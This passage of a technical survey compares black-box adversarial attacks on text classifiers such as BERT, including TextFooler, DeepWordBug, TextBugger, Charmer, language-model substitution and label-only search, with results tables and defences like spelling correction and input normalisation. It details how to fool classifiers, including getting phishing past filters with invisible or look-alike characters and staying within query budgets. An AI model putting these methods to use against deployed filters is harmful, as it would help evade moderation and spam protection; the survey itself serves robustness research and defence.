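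TextFooler's released code mistakenly makes the sentence check stricter by leaving out a division by π. Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians between the two sentence vectors, but the code requires 1 − θ to be at least 0.5. This limits the angle to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, which gives the cosine of 0.88 in the example. With the correct formula, a threshold of 0.5 would allow any angle up to 90 degrees and reject very little. TextAttack reproduces the code's behaviour by using the correct formula with a threshold of 0.841.

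Other settings in TextAttack's version also weaken the filters. It lets nouns and verbs replace each other. It applies the sentence check to windows of 15 words and skips it for shorter texts, which include most of the second sentences in SNLI. It also compares each altered text with the previous one rather than the original, so several small shifts in meaning can add up to a large one.

### Results against BERT

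Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test texts from each dataset. The table gives their results for BERT. The fake news set contains full articles. The attack on SNLI changes only the second sentence of each pair.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
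| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

TextFooler's attack success rate is 87% on MR and 85% on IMDB. In texts of average length, it replaces about three words in an MR sentence and 13 in an IMDB review. It replaces the largest share of words on AG's News, more than one in five.

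The CNN and LSTM did worse than BERT under attack on every classification dataset. On IMDB, TextFooler cut the CNN's accuracy from 89.2% to 0.0% by changing 3.5% of the words, and the LSTM's from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1%. In one MR review, it changed "impossibly contrived situations" to "impossibly engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The LSTM's prediction switched from negative to positive, although the reviewer's complaint was the same.

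The attack had the most difficulty with the fake news dataset against all three networks. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a real article look fake but much harder to make a fake one look real. The 19.3% therefore overstates the danger from someone trying to get a fabricated story past a filter, since they would need to make a fake article look real.

The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, at about five to eight per word for BERT. Ranking the words of an average IMDB review takes 215 queries, and the other 900 or so test synonyms. An attacker can easily run that many on his own model, but on a public service, more than a thousand near-copies of one review from the same account would be easy to notice.

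Jin and colleagues also report how similar the sentence encoder rated the original and altered texts. For BERT, the average similarity was 0.65 on MR and 0.86 on IMDB. Across the classification results, similarity had a nearly linear relationship with the share of words changed, or perturbation rate (r² = 0.94). It therefore adds little information beyond that rate and is weak evidence about meaning.

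### The comparison with earlier attacks

Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with three attacks from 2018. The first relies mainly on misspellings. The second, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues), is a genetic algorithm that, like TextFooler, uses scores and counter-fitted vectors. It keeps 60 altered versions of a text and runs for up to 20 rounds. The third, from *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, is a greedy synonym attack that considers every permitted one-word change at each step and makes the best one.

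| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Misspellings | 86.7% | 6.9% |
| IMDB | Genetic | 97.0% | 14.7% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 99.7% | 5.1% |
| SNLI | Genetic | 70.0% | 23.0% |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 95.8% | 18.0% |
| Yelp | Greedy synonyms | 74.8% | not given |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 97.8% | 10.6% |

TextFooler does best in every row, but the attacks were not tested under equal conditions. The genetic attack's figures come from Alzantot and colleagues, who tested it on classifiers they had trained themselves. They cut the IMDB reviews to 100 words and let the attack change at most 20% of the words. On SNLI they allowed changes to 25% of the words, and the attack had to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse. TextFooler has no limit on the number of words it can change, and any wrong label counts as a success. The greedy attack's Yelp figure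 likewise matches the fall from 95.3% to 24.0% that its paper reports for its own LSTM.

Morris and colleagues later compared the genetic search with TextFooler's search under the same constraints, attacking BERT on 1,000 MR texts. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's on 91.1%. They conclude that TextFooler's advantage in the published figures came from its looser constraints. They report that TextFooler required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the embeddings of a word and its replacement, compared with 0.75 for the genetic attack.

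TextFooler's main advantage is that it needs far fewer queries. In the same test, it used 77 per text, while the genetic search used 3,226, about 42 times as many. Its success rate was four percentage points lower, but that is a worthwhile trade for anyone attacking a live service or generating thousands of texts for training. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) reach a similar view in *Searching for a Search Method*, which compares several searches over the same possible changes. They recommend a greedy search with importance ranking for long texts or when time is short, and otherwise beam search or particle swarm optimisation, another method that improves a population of candidate texts.

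TextFooler needs fewer queries than the older greedy attack because it ranks the words first. The older attack considers 15 neighbours for every word, so a 215-word review has up to 3,225 possible changes at each step. TextFooler ranks the words once, with 215 queries, and then tests at most 50 candidates per word.

### Removing parts of the attack

To measure what the ranking contributes, Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead and kept the share of words changed the same. BERT's accuracy after the random attack was 68.3% on MR, compared with 11.5% after the full attack. On AG's News it was 80.8% instead of 12.5%, and on SNLI 59.2% instead of 4.0%. Most synonyms in most positions therefore don't change BERT's prediction, and the attack depends on finding the few words that the prediction relies on. A random attack with no limit on changes would presumably lower accuracy further,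 but it would also alter the text more.

Removing the sentence check had a much smaller effect. It lowered BERT's accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 6.2% and the number of queries from 166 to 131. Accuracy fell from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB and from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. Jin and colleagues say the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences of under 20 tokens, so the check gives little protection on SNLI.

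The check removes some bad replacements. In "melrose place", the full attack changed "place" to "spot", while the version without the check changed it to "mise". In a review that calls animated faces "very expressive", the version without the check produced "very diction". But the full attack chose "very affective" and also changed "faces" to "face" before "are", so a text can pass the check and still be poor English.

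### Transfer to other classifiers

Jin and colleagues collected the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled one classifier and gave them to the other two. The last row of the table shows each classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews.

| Reviews altered to fool | CNN's accuracy | LSTM's accuracy | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | – | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| LSTM | 74.9% | – | 87.9% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 85.1% | – |
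| None (unaltered) | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.9% |

Reviews that fooled the CNN had almost no effect on BERT. Attacks transferred best from the LSTM to the CNN, but the CNN still classified three out of four of those reviews correctly. An attacker who cannot query the victim model would gain little by running TextFooler on their own model.

On SNLI, accuracy on transferred texts was lower, between 49.4% and 67.7%. Some of the difference may come from replacements that changed the correct answer, which would lower every classifier's measured accuracy. Jin and colleagues also say that texts built against the most accurate model, BERT, transfer better. The IMDB figures don't support this, since texts built against the LSTM fooled the CNN more often than those built against BERT.

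### Training on the altered texts

Jin and colleagues also ran TextFooler on the MR training set, added the texts that fooled BERT to the training data with their correct labels, and retrained BERT. On MR, accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the attack had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. On SNLI, accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 8.3%.

Even this small gain is doubtful. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on MR with 7,382 TextFooler examples, averaged the results over five training runs from different random starting points, and found no significant change in robustness. The results varied so much between runs that they suspect Jin and colleagues trained one model of each kind and got a favourable pair by chance. Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit from adding 1,000 of their genetic attack's texts to the training data. The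 retrained classifier labelled nearly all of those texts correctly but apparently learned nothing from them that helped with new ones.

HotFlip's training examples gave a clearer gain on AG's News, possibly because Ebrahimi and colleagues generated new examples throughout training, while these experiments added a fixed set at the start.

### The original test with readers

Jin and colleagues asked people to judge 100 altered MR sentences and 100 altered SNLI pairs. Two university-educated native English speakers completed each task. The SNLI texts came from attacks on BERT, but the MR texts came from attacks on the LSTM, which needed slightly fewer changes.

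| | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Grammar of originals (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of altered texts (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Similarity in meaning (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

For the last row, the judges called each altered text similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0).

The label agreement on MR is reasonable evidence of validity, though each task had only two judges. The similarity scores are weaker evidence because, as Morris and colleagues argue, people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Later studies that asked stricter questions found that many of TextFooler's replacements fail. Nobody asked the judges whether a text looked altered, so the test did not measure naturalness.

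Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of error in TextFooler's output, including synonyms for the wrong sense of a word and bad grammar. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify", which is close to "show" only in the sense of giving evidence. It also changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle". "Biking" can be a noun or a verb, so the part-of-speech filter accepted the noun "motorcycle".

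The third error is a replacement that changes the correct answer, a particular risk with sentence pairs. If the first sentence says that a kid in a red hat is running, then "a kid is running" follows from it. If TextFooler changes "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence, that sentence no longer follows, because the kid may be a boy. A classifier that switches from entailment to neutral has answered correctly, but TextFooler counts the switch as a success.

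## Other attacks without gradients: misspellings, language-model substitutes and label-only search

TextFooler queries the victim model to rank the words of a text by importance, then changes the most important ones. An attacker can use the same ranking but misspell those words or take replacements from a language model. If the victim model returns only a label, the attacker has no scores to rank words by and needs a different search.

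### DeepWordBug: random typos in important words

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced DeepWordBug, a score-based attack a year older than TextFooler. It can measure a word's importance in four ways. Let F be the victim's score for the original label and x₁ … xₙ the words of the text:

- Replace-1 is the fall in F when an unknown word takes the place of xᵢ.
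- The head score is F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the effect of adding xᵢ to the words before it.
- The tail score is F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ), the effect of adding xᵢ to the words after it.
- The combined score is the head score plus λ times the tail score, where λ is a weight the attacker sets.

If the classifier gives the first four words of the earlier example, "never dull and often brilliant", a positive score of 0.70 and the whole review 0.94 (both scores are invented), the head score of "brilliant" is the difference, 0.24.

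DeepWordBug then edits the top-ranked words until it reaches a fixed limit on character changes. It swaps two neighbouring letters, or substitutes, deletes or inserts one, so "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". It picks the letters at random and never checks whether an edit helped, so it queries the model only to rank the words. Ranking with Replace-1 takes one query for the original text and one for each word, or about 42 for an average AG's News item. TextFooler used 357 queries against BERT on that dataset.

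Random letters are enough because almost any typo makes a word unknown to a word-level classifier, which in effect deletes it. There are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, but a dictionary rarely holds more than 50,000 words. Varying the vocabulary from 5,000 to 20,000 words made little difference.

With 30 edits per text, DeepWordBug cut a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 95.5% to 36.2%. The same number of edits to random words left it at 93.9%. On AG's News, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 24.8%, but 30 edits misspell about three-quarters of the words in an average item. One altered email in the paper begins "sujbect woulg yuo hvae". These results show that the ranking works, but they are poor evidence that a few inconspicuous typos would lower accuracy as much.

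The altered texts transferred well, cutting the accuracy of other LSTMs, including some with different embeddings, from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. TextFooler's synonyms transferred far less, probably because a misspelt word is unknown to every word-level classifier, whereas another classifier may handle a synonym correctly.

Gao and colleagues found that 70% of the unknown words in their email dataset occurred in spam, so the classifier had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of spam. Misspellings therefore worked better at making ordinary mail look like spam than at getting spam past the classifier.

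### TextBugger: choosing between typos and word swaps

TextBugger, which Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, designed in a white-box and a score-based version, tests its edits before making them. The score-based version works as follows:

1. Submit each sentence on its own, discard those that get a different label from the whole document, and rank the rest by confidence.
2. Within the top sentence, rank the words by how far the score falls when each one is deleted.
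3. For the top word, make up to five altered versions and keep the one that lowers the score most.
4. Go on to the next word until the label changes, and give up if the text's similarity to the original drops to 0.8.

Four of TextBugger's five versions of "foolish" are "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" with a zero, and "silly". The fifth inserts a space, as in "aw ful". TextBugger takes its word swaps from the five nearest neighbours in GloVe. Li and colleagues rejected another set of vectors because it puts "better" next to "worst", but they wrongly say that GloVe's neighbours are guaranteed to be similar in meaning, when GloVe puts "west" next to "east". This mistake probably affected few results, because TextBugger chose word swaps less often than most other edits.

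Li and colleagues attacked the 2018 versions of commercial services. On IMDB reviews, TextBugger fooled Microsoft's sentiment service every time by changing 5.7% of the words, while DeepWordBug succeeded on 56.3% of reviews by changing 10%. On toxic comments, TextBugger fooled Google's Perspective API 60.1% of the time and DeepWordBug 33.5%. DeepWordBug's 10% was fixed in these tests, so it could not change more words in difficult texts or fewer in easy ones.

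### Why typos also defeat BERT

BERT can split a misspelling such as "bosfon" into smaller pieces instead of treating it as an unknown word. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that this makes models like BERT more vulnerable to typos than word-level models. A single edit to the inner letters of "beautiful" can produce more than 200 misspellings. A word-level model treats nearly all of them as the same unknown word, so the attacker has only one input to try. BERT splits each one into a different sequence of pieces, so the attacker can choose the most damaging.

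Pruthi and colleagues measured the worst case on SST by trying every permitted edit until one changed the label. They allowed edits only to the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and left stop words alone. One edit per sentence cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Two edits could reduce the accuracy of the classifiers they tested to the level of random guessing.

### Correcting the spelling first

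The obvious defence is to correct the spelling before classifying the text. Gao and colleagues put a ready-made autocorrector in front of an LSTM whose accuracy was 88.45% before the attack.

| DeepWordBug's edit to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with autocorrector |
|---|---|---|
| One insertion | 12.28% | 82.07% |
| One swap | 14.77% | 77.34% |
| One substitution | 12.28% | 74.85% |
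| One deletion | 14.06% | 62.43% |
| Two substitutions | 11.90% | 54.54% |
| Two deletions | 14.25% | 33.67% |

Deletions are the hardest to repair, and an attacker who deletes two letters per word keeps most of the attack's effect.

Pruthi and colleagues instead trained a network to recognise misspelt words from the sentence around them. Its input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" give the same input, so swapping inner letters has no effect. The network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and a second network with a larger vocabulary handles any word the first fails to recognise. On film reviews in which almost every word of four or more letters contained a typo, the two networks together got 6.9% of the words wrong, compared with 11.2% for a good open-source spell-checker.

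Placing this recogniser in front of BERT raised its accuracy under the one-edit attack from 45.8% to 75%. Against swaps alone, accuracy was 64.1% without a defence, 69.2% after adversarial training and 88.3% with the recogniser. Both defences did worse against added letters, with accuracy of 50.0% after adversarial training and 78.0% with the recogniser.

A recogniser that makes fewer mistakes is not always the better defence. Pruthi and colleagues also measured what they call sensitivity, which is high when the recogniser gives many different outputs for different misspellings s′₁ … s′ₙ of the same sentence:

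sensitivity = average over sentences of (number of distinct outputs for s′₁ … s′ₙ) / n

If a recogniser corrects 8 of 10 misspellings of a word and turns the other two into two different wrong words, it produces three distinct outputs from 10 inputs, so its sensitivity is 0.3. A recogniser that corrects only 6 and turns the other four into the neutral word "a" produces two distinct outputs, so its sensitivity is 0.2. The second recogniser makes twice as many mistakes, but it gives the attacker only one wrong output to exploit instead of two. The most robust systems had both a low error rate and low sensitivity.

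Spelling correction also does little against attacks that substitute real words. Microsoft's context-aware spell-checker reduced TextBugger's success against Perspective from 60.1% to 35.6%, but reversed fewer than 10% of the word swaps.

### Charmer: character attacks without the usual limits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that typo defences look strong only because researchers test them against attacks that follow strict rules, such as never adding or removing a space. Their 2024 attack, Charmer, drops such rules but needs the victim model's scores. It treats the text as having an empty slot before, between and after the characters, so "Hello" has five let
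positions and six slots. Filling a slot inserts a character, and emptying a letter's position deletes one.

For each edit, Charmer puts a space in every position in turn and keeps the few positions where this most harms the victim model's prediction. It then tries every character in those positions and makes the best edit. A 200-character text has 401 positions. With an alphabet of 70 characters, plus the option of leaving the position empty, testing everything would take 401 × 71, or 28,471, queries per edit. Ranking the positions first and testing only the best 20 takes 401 + 20 × 71, or 1,821.

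At that setting, the 3.68 edits Charmer averaged against BERT on AG's News would take roughly 6,700 queries per text. That many queries would be practical on the attacker's own copy of a model but conspicuous on a public service. However, Charmer needed fewer edits than DeepWordBug, which averaged 11.75 in the same test, and it fooled BERT on nearly all the texts, compared with only 60.51% for DeepWordBug.

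Earlier character attacks succeeded only 0.96% of the time against the defence in *Robust Encodings* (2020). When Abad Rocamora and colleagues relaxed one rule on what the attacker could do, the success rate rose as high as 98.09%. They also found that adversarial training against word replacements raised the success rate of character attacks by 3.32 percentage points. Developers who rely on either defence should therefore test it against an attacker who can edit any character, including spaces.

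### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows edits that readers can't see. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts but have different numbers. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) lists three other kinds of edit: characters with no visible form, a control character that reverses the direction of the text, and backspaces that remove other characters from view. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that many of these characters are missing from the victim model's vocabulary, so words containing them become unknown tokens or are split into the wrong pieces.

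Criminals were using such characters before researchers tested them on text classifiers. *Fall of Giants* (2021) cites a 2018 phishing campaign that put zero-width characters inside malicious links to get them past Microsoft's filters. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that look-alike and invisible characters also survived delivery by SMS and its successor RCS, and that the messages looked the same on Android and iOS.

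Input normalisation is a simple defence in which the operator replaces look-alike characters with standard letters and deletes invisible characters before classifying a text. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) tests a rule-based version for look-alikes, and the Unicode Consortium publishes a list of easily confused characters. The rules need some care because a few invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as keeping apart two letters that a font would otherwise join.

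### Letting a language model choose the words

TextFooler looks up a word's neighbours without considering the sentence, which is why it put "testify" in a sentence about showing money. An attacker can instead hide the word and have a masked language model such as BERT suggest replacements that fit the context. BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, get their candidates from BERT. Like TextFooler, both use the victim model's confidence scores to decide which words to change. BAE can also insert new words next to existing ones, according to *Breaking BERT* (2025).

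A word that a language model suggests for a gap may have the opposite meaning to the original. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) gives the example of "I love this movie", where hiding "love" can produce "hate" and "dislike" as leading candidates. The search makes this worse because it prefers the candidate that lowers the original label's score most, which against a sentiment classifier will often be the antonym.

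*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) deals with this partly by leaving the original word visible to the model. If the attacker hides "cat" in "I like the cat", nothing in the remaining text favours "cat" over "dog", but leaving the word visible keeps the suggestions closer to it. This also saves time, since one pass through the model gives candidates for every position. BERT still does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so the attack filters out antonyms with a dictionary.

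Maheshwary and colleagues hide the word to be replaced but put the original sentence in front of the incomplete one, so that the language model's input still includes the original word. They then filter the substitutes by word similarity and whole-text similarity, much as TextFooler does. In "Vile and tacky are best adjectives to describe it", their attack changed "adjectives" to "words", while TextFooler changed it to "qualifier".

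They used the same 1,000 test texts as Jin and colleagues. On IMDB, their attack cut BERT's accuracy to 9.5% by changing 4.2% of the words, compared with TextFooler's 13.6% and 6.1%. On MR, the two attacks left similar accuracy, 10.7% and 11.5%. The clearest gain was in grammar, with a measured increase in grammatical errors on SNLI of 1.9%, compared with 9.7% for TextFooler. They admit that some suggested words are still not synonyms.

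*Breaking BERT* describes BERT-Attack as more successful than earlier attacks while changing fewer words. But in a later test by Abad Rocamora and colleagues against BERT on AG's News, BERT-Attack succeeded on 29.90% of texts and BAE on 17.09%, compared with 78.98% for TextFooler. TextFooler's texts differed from the originals by 53 characters on average, compared with 21 for BERT-Attack and 15 for BAE, and scored lowest for similarity of meaning. The two newer attacks were probably running under stricter limits, so the test is weak evidence about whether a language model or a synonym list supplies better candidates.

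### Genetic search

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues combines different versions of the text, so it can undo an earlier change, which a greedy search like TextFooler's never does. To make one version, the attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds up to eight of those neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space. It keeps the four that fit the surrounding words best according to a language model. It then tries each one in the text, queries the victim classifier, and uses the word that most raises the score of the label the attacker wants.

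The attack makes 60 such versions. In each round it keeps the best one and replaces the rest with children of two versions, choosing high-scoring versions as parents more often. A child takes each word at random from one parent or the other. For example, a child of "a boring film with terrible acting" and "a dull film with horrific acting" might be "a boring film with horrific acting". The attack then changes one more word in each child. This takes around 240 queries per round, or nearly 5,000 if the search runs for all 20 rounds.

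On IMDB, the genetic attack succeeded on 97% of reviews and changed 14.7% of the words. A greedy version, which repeatedly applied the same word-change step to a single text, succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. But the greedy version picks its words at random, so it lacks the ranking that brings TextFooler's results close to the genetic attack's.

Twenty volunteers gave the altered reviews their original label in 92.3% of their answers. But they noticed differences, rating the altered texts 2.23 on average on a scale from 1 (very similar to the original) to 4 (very different).

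### Searching with only the label

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, also by Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, gets round the lack of scores by measuring something the attacker can compute at home, the similarity between the altered text x′ and the original x:

maximise Sim(x, x′), subject to F(x′) ≠ F(x)

The victim's label only has to confirm that x′ still fools it. The attack has three stages:

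1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes, up to 30% of the words. The synonyms come from a counter-fitted space, as in TextFooler.
2. Put each original word back on its own, and note which versions still fool the victim. Then restore the words for good, starting with those that most improve similarity, and stop before the label changes back.
3. Improve what remains with a genetic algorithm that uses similarity as its score. For each word still altered, it tries the original again, then every other synonym, and keeps the most similar version that still fools the victim.

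Suppose the victim labels "a dull film with terrible acting" as negative, and the first stage produces "a tedious movie with horrific acting", which the victim labels positive. The second stage might restore "film" and "dull" without changing the positive label. If restoring "terrible" would make the label negative again, the third stage looks for a closer substitute than "horrific".

On IMDB, the first stage changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring words reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic stage reduced it further to 3.1%. The table compares the finished attack with TextFooler's published results, both against BERT.

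| Dataset | TextFooler: accuracy after | TextFooler: words changed | Label-only: accuracy after | Label-only: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| AG's News | 12.5% | 22.0% | 5.8% | 12.2% |
| Yelp | 6.6% | 13.9% | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| IMDB | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 18.5% | 5.2% | 16.7% |

Surprisingly, the label-only attack does better on four of the five datasets despite having less information. This is partly because it searches for much longer and can undo its changes. It also has no minimum similarity for the whole text, while TextFooler rejects any candidate that falls below one. On SNLI, the label-only attack's finished texts had an average similarity of only 0.45.

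Evaluators gave the original label to 96% of a sample of altered IMDB reviews and 92% of altered SNLI pairs, but one of the paper's examples looks invalid. It changes "larger ski resorts" to "larger skating resorts" in the second sentence of a pair, and BERT's answer changes from entailment to neutral. Neutral is the better answer, because the first sentence mentions only ski resorts.

The paper gives no query totals, but its settings imply a limit. In an IMDB review of average length, the first stage changes about 43 words and the second leaves about 13 of them changed. These two stages together take fewer than 130 queries. The third stage may revisit each of the 13 words 25 times and test up to 51 options each time, which would take 16,575 queries. Checking up to 30 new combinations in each of 100 rounds adds up to 3,000 more. The total could therefore approach 20,000, compared with TextFooler's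 average of 1,134. An attacker could save many of these queries by computing the similarity first and submitting only the synonyms that improve it.

### Cutting the number of queries

Later label-only attacks mostly try to use fewer queries. LeapAttack uses random samples to estimate where the decision boundary lies and moves the text towards it in steps, while HQA-Attack estimates a promising direction in the space of word vectors. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes both and calls HQA-Attack the state of the art, but argues that such attacks still need too many queries for real use. It instead builds adversarial texts to transfer from one model to another. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* also relies on a substitute model, trained on coarse labels obtained by clustering.

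*PivotAttack* (2026) abandons the heavily altered starting text, because working back from it uses up queries and lowers the quality of the result. Instead, it searches for "pivot words", groups of words that hold the prediction in place, and changes those. *LBA* (2026) treats the task as sampling from a probability distribution to stay within a small query limit, and tests this method on six models ranging from BERT to GPT-4o. Both papers report beating earlier label-only attacks, but these results come from the papers' own tests.

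*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) presents an attack that rewrites whole sentences instead of replacing words, using only the system's final label. The target system has one component that retrieves evidence and another that draws a conclusion from it. The attack rewrites sentences because a synonym that misleads one component may not affect the other. Rewriting gives an attacker far more freedom than a list of synonyms, but it makes validity harder to check because there is no longer a short list of changed words to compare with the original.

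## The attacks compared on the same classifiers

HotFlip, universal triggers and DeepFool require the gradients of the victim model or a similar one, while TextFooler requires only the victim's scores. Only universal triggers let an attacker skip a new search for each text.

| Attack | Access while building | Access while using | What changes | One text or all | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
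| HotFlip | White-box | Same, since each text needs a new search | Characters or words | One | Dozens of forward and backward passes per text |
| Universal triggers | White-box, on the victim or a substitute | None | A few added tokens | All | One long search over a set of labelled texts |
| DeepFool on text | White-box | Same, since each text needs a new search | Embeddings, then words | One | A few gradient steps per text, and badly damaged wording |
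| TextFooler | Score-based | Same, since each text needs a new search | Words | One | Dozens to thousands of queries per text |

*destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla language models, groups universal triggers with HotFlip as white-box attacks. For universal triggers, that label describes only the search for the trigger phrase, not its later use.

### Why published success rates cannot be ranked

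HotFlip's published success rate on AG's News is 98%, while TextFooler's works out at 87%. The difference doesn't show that HotFlip is the stronger attack, because Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level network and allowed misspellings, whereas Jin and colleagues attacked BERT and allowed only synonyms.

Constraints can affect the success rate even more. When Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted HotFlip to words of similar meaning and the same part of speech, it fooled a CNN on only 2% of SST sentences. Xu and colleagues ran a word-level HotFlip with looser constraints on similar film-review sentences. Changing one word per sentence cut an LSTM's accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%, a success rate of 62%.

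Yoo and colleagues found that papers proposing a new search method often change the constraints at the same time, so readers can't tell which change helped. Jin and colleagues did this when they compared TextFooler with the genetic attack. In a more serious case, a 2019 paper claimed that its random sampling method beat the genetic attack, but the method had no constraints to preserve the meaning of the text.

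The number of words TextFooler could change also differed. Jin and colleagues set no limit, while Xu and colleagues allowed at most seven.

### Comparing texts at equal accuracy

Almost any attack succeeds more often if it is allowed to damage the text more. Xu and colleagues therefore adjusted each attack until it lowered the classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level, and then compared the quality of the altered texts. For Yelp reviews, they did this at three levels, about 90%, 80% and 70%. Most attacks could push accuracy to 30% or lower, but only by severely damaging the text.

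Xu and colleagues tested six attacks: DeepFool with rounding to the nearest word, word-level HotFlip, TextFooler, two versions of the fast gradient method, and an attack called TYC. Like DeepFool, TYC moves embeddings and looks up the nearest words, but it puts the new words into the text one at a time, starting where the classifier is most vulnerable. They controlled the strength of DeepFool by varying the overshoot, and that of HotFlip and TextFooler by varying the maximum number of changed words.

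The attacks targeted a CNN, a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) and a BiLSTM with attention, which gives more weight to words such as "awesome". The table shows the results for the attention BiLSTM on Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. Its accuracy on these reviews was 96.8% before the attack. The semantic score is 100 times the cosine between the sentence vectors of the original and altered texts. The fluency score is the change in a language model's rating of the text, so values near zero are better.

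| Target accuracy | Attack | Accuracy after | BLEU | Semantic score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | DeepFool | 94.7% | 20.1 | 61.7 | −20.6 |
| About 90% | HotFlip | 92.5% | 92.6 | 66.5 | −3.7 |
| About 80% | DeepFool | 86.8% | 13.4 | 27.6 | −10.1 |
| About 80% | HotFlip | 80.3% | 85.6 | 47.9 | −7.0 |
| About 80% | TextFooler | 86.5% | 92.6 | 88.7 | −1.8 |
| About 70% | DeepFool | 72.1% | 3.1 | −28.5 | −12.6 |
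| About 70% | HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 | −7.8 |
| About 70% | TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 | −2.9 |

TextFooler has no result at 90% accuracy because changing one word per review already lowered accuracy to 86.5%. The attacks are only loosely matched at 80%, since HotFlip lowered accuracy considerably more than the other two. The results at 70% are a fairer comparison, and TextFooler scores best on all three measures of text quality.

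DeepFool's BLEU of 3.1 means that almost none of the original wording survived, whereas Gong and colleagues had reported that their DeepFool texts differed from the originals by only a few words. In a follow-up study, *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) blame the loss of wording on replacing every word with the nearest neighbour of its altered embedding. But TYC, which replaces words one at a time, doesn't solve the problem. At 75.3% accuracy, it had a BLEU of 41.2 and a semantic score of −7.6, and it turned "unresonable and hard to deal with! avoid when looking into a home" into "homeschoolers and tantrumming to marker with! australasia blerg quotation into a home".

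The automatic fluency score is not always reliable. On the BiLSTM without attention, DeepFool cut accuracy to 72.0% with a BLEU of 2.9, yet its texts scored slightly higher than the originals on the language model's fluency measure, at +0.5. Xu and colleagues call DeepFool's sentences incoherent and take such scores as a reason to be cautious about the metric.

An attack can also affect one class much more than the other, which overall accuracy doesn't show. In the 2021 study, an early version of Xu and colleagues' own attack left accuracy at 66.0%, but the classifier got 99.8% of positive reviews right and only 28.4% of negative ones. They saw a similar imbalance with DeepFool. Two attacks that leave the same accuracy may therefore be useful to different people. For example, a restaurant owner who wants complaints classified as positive gains nothing from an attack that only causes errors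 on positive reviews.

### HotFlip ran with fewer constraints

The comparison between HotFlip and TextFooler is uneven. Xu and colleagues ran TextFooler with counter-fitted embeddings and its usual checks on word similarity, part of speech and sentence meaning. They ran HotFlip with ordinary GloVe embeddings, and the only limit they list for it is the number of changed words. The version of HotFlip in Morris and colleagues' TextAttack is much stricter. It changes at most two words, and each replacement must have the same part of speech as the original and a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

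HotFlip's looser rules let it replace "hard" with "ginko" in the review quoted above, while TextFooler replaced it with "tough". Neither change affects BLEU much, because BLEU counts matching words, but "ginko" makes no sense in that sentence. The gap between semantic scores of 38.1 and 84.1 therefore mostly reflects TextFooler's filters and better synonyms. It is not evidence that choosing words by gradient produces worse text than choosing them by score. With the same filters, HotFlip would probably have produced better sentences but fooled the classifier less often.

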